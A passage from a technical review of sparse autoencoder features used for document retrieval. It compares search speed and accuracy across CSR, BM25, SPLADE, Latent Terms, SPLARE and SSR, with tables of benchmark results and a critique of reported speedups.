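Search times for dense embeddings hardly change below 16 numbers, as expected if fixed overhead dominates. Sparse codes avoid much of this overhead, so they are 6 times as fast to search at size 2 but only 1.2 times as fast at size 64. At equal storage, their speed advantage is somewhat larger. For example, a code with 8 active features is 2.8 times as fast to search as a dense embedding of 16 numbers.

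The last row is surprising because sparse routines normally lose their advantage when a quarter of the entries are non-zero. ReLU may have left far fewer than 4,096 features above zero, which could explain the result.

CSRv2's advertised 300-fold speedup is for a code with two active features, measured against the full embedding of 4,096 numbers. Cutting a Matryoshka embedding to two numbers already makes search 49 times as fast, so sparsity accounts for only the remaining factor of 6. The sparse code also loses about a quarter of the full embedding's retrieval score.

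Wen and colleagues report that CSR is 2.1 times as fast as dense embeddings of the same size at k = 16, close to the 2.2 in the table. Larger dictionaries made sparse search faster, presumably because the codes overlapped less. This benefit is hard to use because CSR's accuracy fell once the dictionary was more than four times as long as the embedding. CSR's speed advantage also increased as the database grew from 500,000 to 10 million entries.

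The CSR paper's best-known speedup figure is inconsistent. The text reports that CSR makes search on text embeddings 61 times as fast at similar accuracy, but the table it refers to lists relative times of 37.6 for the full NV-Embed-V2 embedding and 1.0 for CSR. The appendix describes the timing procedure but doesn't explain the difference. Guo and colleagues' measurements don't settle which figure is right, because for embeddings of the same length they imply speedups of about 86 at k = 16 and 21 at k = 64, a range that includes both. The introduction also reports a 69-fold speedup on ImageNet, but the baseline is unclear.

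The same table also compares CSR with Matryoshka embeddings at equal storage, a more useful comparison for someone choosing between compressed embeddings. Matryoshka embeddings of 64 numbers take as much space as CSR's 32 active features, and searching them took roughly 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6 times as long. Exhaustive search should take the same time in all three cases, so the spread gives an idea of the measurement error.

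Attimonelli and colleagues report larger gains with 128 active features. Searching 542,000 news photographs took 17.3 seconds with sparse codes and 423.8 seconds with dense embeddings of 4,096 numbers, so sparse search was 24.5 times as fast. It was 17.9 times as fast on a collection of 202,000 images, but slower than dense search on one of 5,000. But the dense baseline may have been slow. With about 20,000 queries, searching the news photographs takes roughly 4 × 10¹³ multiplications, which an H100 running an efficient routine can do in a few seconds.

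Searching by rebuilt embeddings, which Kasalický and colleagues found more accurate, takes more computation. At k = 32, their formula requires 1,024 products, more than the 768 multiplications needed for the original embedding. A system can avoid this by multiplying the matrix K by the query's code once, which gives one number per feature. Each document then needs only 32 lookups and multiplications, plus a division by its stored length.

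### What the timings leave out

These search times exclude the time needed to compute the embedding. Documents need this step only once, but every new query has to pass through the embedding model before the SAE can encode it. At the rate Guo and colleagues measured, Qwen3-Embedding-4B takes 0.16 seconds per document, more than twice the longest search time in the table above. Queries are usually shorter and take less time, but a user may still notice little difference from a faster search. Faster search matters more to a company that handles many queries at once and wants to use fewer machines.

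After computing the scores, a search also has to pick out the highest ones. This step took 18% to 38% of the GPU time in Sharma's system, and sparse codes do not necessarily make it faster.

The most important omission is approximate search. All the timings come from comparing each query with every document, which large systems usually avoid. HNSW, a common index for approximate search, links each vector to some of its neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the query. Kasalický and colleagues note that pgvector, an extension of the PostgreSQL database, supports HNSW for sparse vectors, but give no search times for it. If an index leaves only a few thousand candidates to compare, the sparse codes could lose their speed advantage, as they did on the collection of 5,000 images.

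## Retrieval with an inverted index of learned features

An inverted index lists, for each word or feature, the documents where the word appears or the feature is active. A search reads only the lists for the words or features in the query, so it skips most documents. Search engines have long indexed words this way, and sparse codes can be indexed the same way.

### How the index scores documents

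Suppose a collection has three documents. A is about nurses' pay, B is about tax on wages, and C is a soup recipe. The index stores one list per feature:

| Feature | Documents and values |
|---|---|
| Nursing | A 0.6 |
| Salaries | A 0.7, B 0.5 |
| Tax | B 0.9 |
| Cooking | C 0.9 |
| Practical advice | A 0.2, B 0.2, C 0.2 |

The query "How much do nurses earn?" activates nursing at 0.9 and salaries at 0.8. The search reads only those two lists and, for each document in them, adds up the products of the query and document activations. A scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.10, and B scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. C is in neither list, so the search doesn't score it.

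If the query also activates the practical advice feature at 0.1, the search has to read three more entries, doubling the total. Each document gains 0.02, so the ranking stays the same. In MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages, a feature active in half of them adds 4.4 million entries to every search that uses it. Features that are active in almost every document therefore slow the search and do little to distinguish documents.

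The cost of a search depends on how many features an average query shares with an average document. If feature j is active in a share pⱼ of queries and a share rⱼ of documents, that number is

p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + … + pₙrₙ.

*From Tokens to Concepts* (Zong, Vast and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to compare indexes. On MS MARCO, a value of 1 means a simple search reads 8.8 million entries per query. Codes with 32 active features spread evenly over a dictionary of 16,384 would have a value of only 1/16, but a single feature active in every query and document would add 1.

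### Searching by words: BM25 and SPLADE

BM25, a scoring formula from the 1990s, is still the standard baseline for search by words. In the form given by Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, the score of document D is the sum, over the query words that occur in it, of

IDF(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁K), with K = 1 − b + b × (length of D / average length).

Here f is the number of times word t occurs in D, and k₁ and b are constants. For a document of average length and k₁ = 1.2, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence, 1.4 for two and 2.0 for ten, so repeating a word soon stops helping. K lowers the score of long documents, which contain more words by chance. The first factor, the inverse document frequency, rewards rare words:

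IDF(t) = log [(N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)],

where N is the number of documents and n the number that contain t. In MS MARCO, a word found in 1,000 passages gets a weight of 9.1, a word found in 1% of them gets 4.6, and a word found in half gets 0.

BM25 misses a document about automobiles when the query says "car", an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). SPLADE, which Formal, Piwowarski and Clinchant introduced in 2021, adds related words to both texts. It uses a model such as BERT, which learned to guess hidden words and so can give every word in its vocabulary a score at each token position. If vᵢⱼ is the score of word j at position i, the text's weight for that word is

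wⱼ = maxᵢ log(1 + ReLU(vᵢⱼ)).

A document about neural networks can get a positive weight for "deep learning" even if it never uses the phrase. The logarithm keeps one very high score from dominating, since a score of 1 becomes 0.69 and a score of 10 becomes only 2.4. The similarity between a query and a document is the dot product of their weights.

Without a penalty, SPLADE would give small weights to thousands of words. Its training therefore penalizes words that are active in many documents, as *Semantic Search for Information Retrieval* (2025) explains. The penalty, known as the FLOPS loss, squares each word's average weight over a batch of texts and adds up the squares. One word with an average weight of 0.4 adds 0.16 to the penalty, while four words with 0.1 each add 0.04 in total. Training thus spreads the weight over many short lists in the index instead of a few long ones.

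SPLADE still depends on its model's vocabulary, which has one entry for "bank" in both the river and finance senses but can have separate entries for "Indian" and "indian". SAE features might fix both problems, because each meaning of a word can have its own feature and different words for the same thing can share one.

### Composite codes

Search researchers were using sparse autoencoders before the interpretability work of 2023. Lassance, Formal and Clinchant presented *Composite Code Sparse Autoencoders for first stage retrieval* at the SIGIR conference in 2021. Their autoencoder turns a dense embedding into a code of C chunks with L units each. Exactly one unit in each chunk is active, with a value of 1. A softmax over each chunk makes the choice of unit trainable.

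With 64 chunks of 256 units, a code takes 64 × 8 bits, or 64 bytes. An inverted index for MS MARCO would need up to 192 bytes per passage, because it stores the passage's 24-bit number in 64 lists. A query also has 64 active units, so the search reads 64 lists. If documents are spread evenly, each list holds 1/256 of the collection, and the search scores at most a quarter of all documents. Larger chunks would shorten the lists. Each chunk has exactly one active unit, similar to the single choice per part in product quantization, whereas a TopK SAE can put its active features anywhere in the dictionary.

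### Indexing the embeddings of a frozen model

Park and colleagues also built an inverted index with their MS MARCO SAE, which was trained only to reconstruct embeddings from a frozen SimLM model. Scoring follows BM25, with a feature's value in place of a word count. The IDF factor matters because the most frequent features tend to be abstract and hard to interpret.

The table compares two versions of this index with word-based search on MS MARCO. "Shared" is the average number of features or words that a query and a passage have in common.

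| Method | MRR | Shared | Index size |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.183 | 0.13 | 0.67 GB |
| SPLADE-max | 0.340 | 1.35 | 2.60 GB |
| SAE features, smaller index | 0.343 | 0.11 | 0.57 GB |
| SAE features, larger index | 0.368 | 0.74 | 1.27 GB |
| SimLM embeddings | 0.411 | | |

Searching the smaller index takes as little computation as BM25 and is about as accurate as SPLADE-max. The larger index, with about 65 active features per passage, has an MRR of 0.368, compared with 0.347 for embeddings reconstructed by an SAE with 64 active features. The BM25-style weighting therefore probably recovers some of what the SAE loses.

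However, SPLADE-v3 is a stronger word-based model than SPLADE-max, and it reached 0.387 in Zong and colleagues' tests with a smaller language model than SimLM's. On a separate 2020 set of MS MARCO queries with more complete relevance judgements, even SPLADE-max beat the larger SAE index, with an nDCG@10 of 67.1% against 63.4%. Clavié and colleagues add that the SAE had trained on the collection it was tested on.

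### Treating token features as words

Clavié and colleagues avoid both the pooled embedding and the training on search data. Their method, Latent Terms, works as follows:

1. A frozen search model reads a text and produces a vector for each token.
2. A TopK SAE turns each vector into a code with 16 active features out of 32,768.
3. The codes of all the tokens are added up, and each total is replaced by its square root.
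4. BM25 scores the documents, using these numbers as word counts and multiplying each term by the feature's value in the query.

The SAE is trained only to reconstruct token vectors from ordinary web pages. The table gives average nDCG@10, in percent, over the BEIR benchmark's 15 collections. Contriever and Nomic normally search with one vector per text, while GTE-ModernColBERT compares the vectors of individual tokens.

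| Frozen model | Its normal search | Latent Terms |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, not trained for search | | 24.5 |
| Contriever | 41.5 | 47.4 |
| Nomic | 52.1 | 52.6 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 54.7 | 50.0 |

BM25 on the original words scores 41.9 and SPLADE-v3 scores 50.2. The poor result with plain BERT shows that the features are useful for search only after the model has been trained for retrieval.

The gain for Contriever is large, but the gain for Nomic depends on tuning. Clavié and colleagues adjusted the BM25 constants for each collection. On the 14 collections where they also report untuned results, Latent Terms with Nomic averages 53.6 with tuning and 52.7 without, compared with 53.0 for Nomic's own embeddings. Nomic's lead over SPLADE-v3 is weak evidence for SAE features, because the two models differ in much more than their vocabulary. Word matching still works better on some collections.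 On ArguAna, where the task is to find counterarguments, SPLADE-v3 scores 50.9 and Latent Terms with Nomic scores 46.2.

Keeping features from every token helps most on LIMIT, a test in which each document lists many simple attributes. A single vector cannot represent all their combinations. Contriever returns 2% of the relevant documents in its first ten results, while Latent Terms returns 41% using the same frozen model. SPLADE-v3 returns 58% and BM25 returns 94%, so words remain far better than these learned features for exact matching.

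### Why the frequency of features matters

In ordinary language, the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second and ten times as often as the tenth, a pattern called Zipf's law. BM25 relies on this unevenness. If every word occurred in the same number of documents, IDF would give them all the same weight and could no longer distinguish informative matches from trivial ones.

Clavié and colleagues found that SAE features roughly follow Zipf's law on MS MARCO, with a group of extremely frequent features at the top. SPLADE's words do not, because the FLOPS loss punishes frequent ones. The two kinds of code therefore need different scoring. On five BEIR collections, the average nDCG@10 was:

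| Codes | Dot product | BM25 |
|---|---|---|
| SPLADE-v3 | 56.8 | 45.5 |
| Latent Terms with Nomic | 38.1 | 58.2 |

SAE codes have many matches on nearly universal features, and a plain dot product gives these as much weight as matches on rare features. Training an SAE only on reconstruction does not discourage such common features, because a feature that helps rebuild most vectors reduces reconstruction error.

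Those frequent features also fill the longest lists in the index. Removing the 327 most frequent features, 1% of the dictionary, lowered nDCG@10 on MS MARCO only from 41.0 to 40.5. Removing 10% lowered it to 37.6, so most of the frequent features carry useful information. Clavié and colleagues do not report index sizes or search times, so it is unclear whether Latent Terms is as efficient as ordinary BM25.

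Gemini 3 Pro also sorted the features into three types. About a third respond to a particular word, such as "bridge", whatever the context. A tenth respond to one idea in several wordings, such as "buy" and "purchase". The rest cover broad topics, such as archaeology. An index of SAE features is therefore partly an index of words, which may explain why it handles exact matches better than a single embedding does.

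### Replacing SPLADE's vocabulary

Zong and colleagues kept SPLADE's training and changed only the vocabulary. They froze DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and trained a TopK SAE with 65,536 features on its token vectors for MS MARCO text. They then dropped the decoder, replaced the layer that scores words with the encoder, and trained DistilBERT and the encoder together for search. The training targets came from a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads the query and the document together. They still needed the FLOPS loss, because a passage's tokens activate different features, so the passage as a whole activates many. Training for reconstruction and search at the same time made the results worse.

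The table compares models trained the same way for search, along with SPLADE-v3, which had more elaborate training. LoTTE contains questions on specialised topics, and its score is the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five results.

| Vocabulary | MRR, MS MARCO | LoTTE | Shared | Active per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.377 | 68.9% | 1.47 | 118 |
| Words, at most 8 per token | 0.375 | 69.4% | 0.67 | 90 |
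| SAE features, 8 per token | 0.376 | 68.8% | 0.67 | 109 |
| SAE features, 16 per token | 0.382 | 69.4% | 1.37 | 191 |
| Random directions, 8 per token | 0.368 | 68.2% | 1.16 | 134 |
| Words, SPLADE-v3 | 0.387 | 70.3% | 1.40 | 165 |

In English, ordinary SPLADE halves the number of shared entries at the same accuracy when each token may activate only eight words (second row). SAE features give the same saving, so the benefit comes from the limit rather than the SAE, although Zong and colleagues conclude that SAE features make SPLADE more efficient. Training the SAE first is still worthwhile, because it gives better accuracy than random directions with little more than half as many shared entries.

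The resulting index for MS MARCO is 3 GiB, and a query takes under 10 milliseconds. ColBERTv2, which stores a vector for every token, needs 20 GiB and 58 milliseconds per query. It is slightly more accurate, with an MRR of 0.383 when built on the same DistilBERT and 0.397 on the larger BERT.

The features separate some meanings as intended. One responds to "spring" as a season and another to box springs and the town of Bonita Springs. But four features cover financial banks, and a fifth covers both the surname Banks and the Outer Banks, a chain of islands. If a query activates one of the four and a relevant document activates another, the index does not match them.

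### A frozen SAE inside a large language model

*Learning Retrieval Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Formal, Louis and colleagues, 2026) keeps the SAE frozen and trains the language model, reversing the usual arrangement. Its method, SPLARE, attaches a public Llama Scope SAE with about 131,000 features to layer 26 of Llama-3.1-8B, then uses LoRA to adapt the language model so that it activates features useful for search. As in SPLADE, the code for a text keeps each feature's highest value across all tokens, and training uses a cross-encoder's scores and the FLOPS loss.

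The baseline is a SPLADE model built on the same Llama model as SPLARE and trained the same way. After training on MS MARCO alone, the two are almost equal in English. SPLARE has an MRR of 0.408 on MS MARCO, against 0.400 for SPLADE, and an average nDCG@10 of 50.2% on 13 BEIR collections, against 50.0%. They differ more on other tests. The next table gives the average nDCG@10, in percent, on several groups of tests, after training on MS MARCO alone and after training on a larger multilingual collection.

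| Tests | Words, English training | SAE, English training | Words, multilingual training | SAE, multilingual training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52.9 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 59.3 |
| Multilingual | 54.3 | 56.3 | 61.7 | 62.3 |
| Medicine | 61.0 | 62.9 | 67.6 | 67.7 |
| Law | 49.0 | 51.2 | 60.7 | 60.8 |
| Chemistry | 75.9 | 70.0 | 77.4 | 78.1 |
| Computer code | 57.3 | 55.1 | 64.3 | 63.0 |

The broader training data removes most of the differences between the vocabularies, whichever one they favored. Code is the exception, perhaps because SPLARE's features can reflect the wrong sense of a programming term. In one failed search, the query asks for a change that adds "pools", meaning groups of processes that share work. More than a quarter of SPLARE's score for the right document comes from a feature described as vacation comfort and amenities, and another contributing feature is about swimming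 pools. SPLARE ranks the document tenth, while SPLADE ranks it third by matching the word "pool" itself. Formal and colleagues suggest training SAEs on code for such searches.

Their feature descriptions come from Neuronpedia and describe the original Llama model. Freezing the SAE keeps its directions fixed, but the adapted model may activate them on different kinds of text. When Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, most features changed which kinds of input they activated on.

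SPLARE's index is larger than those built on small models. SPLARE keeps up to 40 features per query and 400 per document. With three bytes for a passage's number and two for a feature's value, 400 entries would take 2,000 bytes per passage, or nearly 18 gigabytes for MS MARCO. Searching the index with an approximate method takes about 5 milliseconds per query, not counting the time Llama takes to process the query. Keeping only 100 features per document lowers SPLARE's score on the English tests by 2%, compared with more than 6% for the word-based model.

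Dense embeddings remain more accurate. Qwen3-Embedding-8B scores 70.9% on the multilingual tests and 69.4% on the English ones, about 9 and 10 points more than SPLARE. Formal and colleagues trained SPLARE only on public data, so part of this gap may come from the data rather than the sparse codes.

### Searching across languages

SAE features help most when the query and the document are in different languages. XTREME-UP tests this by pairing questions in 20 languages, most of them spoken in South Asia, with English passages that contain the answers. After training on English alone, SPLARE had an average MRR of 0.426, compared with 0.305 for the word-based model. The two models were close on Hindi (0.570 and 0.547) but far apart on Kannada (0.465 and 0.190) and Pashto (0.373 and 0.022).

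SPLADE can match a Pashto question to an English passage only if it represents both with some of the same vocabulary words, and it seems not to learn to do this from English examples. For one Tamil question about how much heat a person can withstand, SPLADE's representations of the question and the correct passage shared only seven words, including "human", "Human" and "humans". SPLARE also matched them on features for temperature, fever and averages, and ranked the passage second, compared with 73rd for SPLADE.

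Multilingual training narrowed the gap on XTREME-UP to 0.586 against 0.562. After this training, SPLARE led by 71.7% to 69.9% on MIRACL, where the question and documents are in the same language. It was slightly behind on separate collections of French and German tests. An SAE vocabulary is therefore most useful for languages with little or no training data for search.

Zong and colleagues found smaller gains with a multilingual DistilBERT and an SAE trained on translations of MS MARCO into several languages. Both vocabularies allowed at most eight active entries per token, so this comparison avoids the problem in their English one. Average MRR over seven languages was about the same, at 0.244 for SAE features and 0.242 for words. But queries and documents shared 26% fewer entries with SAE features, so search takes less computation.

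They also encoded 2,048 passages together with their translations. On average, only 11.5 of a passage's 163 active features were active in every language, compared with 8.6 of 180 words, so most of these features are tied to particular languages. Formal and colleagues describe the features of their larger model as mostly independent of language, so language independence may depend more on the model's size or training data than on the use of an SAE.

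### One sparse code per token

The designs so far combine the codes of all the tokens into one list per document. ColBERT and its successors keep the tokens apart. For each query token, they find the most similar token in the document, and they add up these similarities:

S(Q, D) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ).

This score, called MaxSim, is accurate but resource-intensive, because every token needs its own vector. ColBERTv2 groups the vectors with k-means clustering, which takes days for a large collection, and searches only the groups nearest to each query token.

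*No More K-means* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the clusters with SAE features. Its method, Single-stage Sparse Retrieval (SSR), represents each token with 32 active features out of 16,384. For each feature, an inverted index lists the documents that contain it, along with the feature's highest value on any token in each document. Adding a new document only adds entries to these lists, whereas a clustered index has to be rebuilt.

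The stored maxima are enough to find candidates but not to compute MaxSim. Suppose a query token has two active features, each with value 1. One document token has only the first feature, at 0.9, and another has only the second, at 0.8. MaxSim counts only the better match, 0.9, but the maxima add up to 1.7. The faster version of SSR therefore makes a rough selection of 2,000 documents using the four strongest features of each query token, then computes MaxSim for those documents from the tokens' full codes.

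Guo and colleagues give a bound on the error of replacing a dot product between two token vectors with one between their codes. If the vectors have length at most B, the SAE's reconstructions are off by at most ε, and the codes have length at most C, the error is at most

2Bε + ε² + δC²,

where δ measures how far the active feature directions are from being perpendicular and of length 1. The bound is loose. For vectors of length 1 and a squared reconstruction error of 0.1, ε is 0.32, and the first two terms alone come to 0.73. The evidence that SSR works has to come from experiments.

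In their main experiment, Guo and colleagues trained on MS MARCO with BERT as the language model. The table gives the average nDCG@10 over MS MARCO and 13 BEIR collections, and the time per query on MS MARCO.

| Method | nDCG@10 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| ColBERTv2 | 49.5% | 56.9 ms |
| ColBERTv2 with PLAID, a faster search engine | 49.6% | 37.1 ms |
| SPLADE-v3 | 51.2% | 16.6 ms |
| SSR | 52.9% | 17.5 ms |
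| SSR with an added code for the whole text | 53.4% | 19.5 ms |

SSR takes about half as long as PLAID, but only with the rough selection. Without it, SSR takes 38.6 milliseconds, slightly longer than PLAID. The faster version therefore has two stages, although the method is described as "single-stage" retrieval. It is more accurate than SPLADE-v3 but no faster.

Dropping k-means speeds up indexing. SSR indexed MS MARCO in about 7.5 hours, while ColBERTv2 took more than 100. Peak memory fell from 274 gigabytes to 35. On CPUs, SSR answered a query in 49 milliseconds and PLAID in 156, with almost the same MRR.

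The saving in storage is less certain. Guo and colleagues report an index of 18.5 gigabytes, compared with 22.1 for PLAID. Their index takes about 2,100 bytes per passage. But the token codes for a passage of just 32 tokens would take 4,096 bytes, with 32 active features per token and four bytes per feature. The 18.5 gigabytes therefore probably include the inverted lists but not the token codes that the final scoring needs.

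The SAE is trained with CSR's loss plus a contrastive loss on the MaxSim scores of relevant and irrelevant passages. The contrastive loss raised the average from 48.2% to 52.9%, a larger gain than all the other extra terms combined. The paper does not specify whether BERT's weights were also trained, but they probably were, because SSR reached 46.4% with the reconstruction loss alone, while Latent Terms reached only 24.5% with a BERT that had not been trained for retrieval.

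In a second experiment, which shows the SAE's effect more clearly, Guo and colleagues froze llama-embed-nemotron-8b, a large embedding model, and trained only the SAE. The average rose from 65.8% with the original embeddings to 66.4% with the SAE, and to 67.1% with the added code for the whole text. A plain linear layer trained on the same frozen token vectors reached 66.1%. The SAE therefore adds at most about one point of accuracy here, though its codes can also be used in an inverted index.

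### How large the vocabulary should be

A vocabulary of SAE features can be any size, unlike a language model's list of words, but results differ on whether a larger one helps. With public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, SPLARE improved steadily as the dictionary grew from about 16,000 to a million features. Zong and colleagues gained only about 0.3 points per doubling on one test and almost nothing on the others. Clavié and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement, and SSR's accuracy peaked at 16,384 features.

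Guo and colleagues suggest that a large dictionary assigns related tokens to different features, so a query and its answer share fewer features. The four features for "bank" are a small example of this problem. SPLARE may avoid it because its language model is trained for search with the dictionary already in place, and can learn to activate the same features for a question and its answer.
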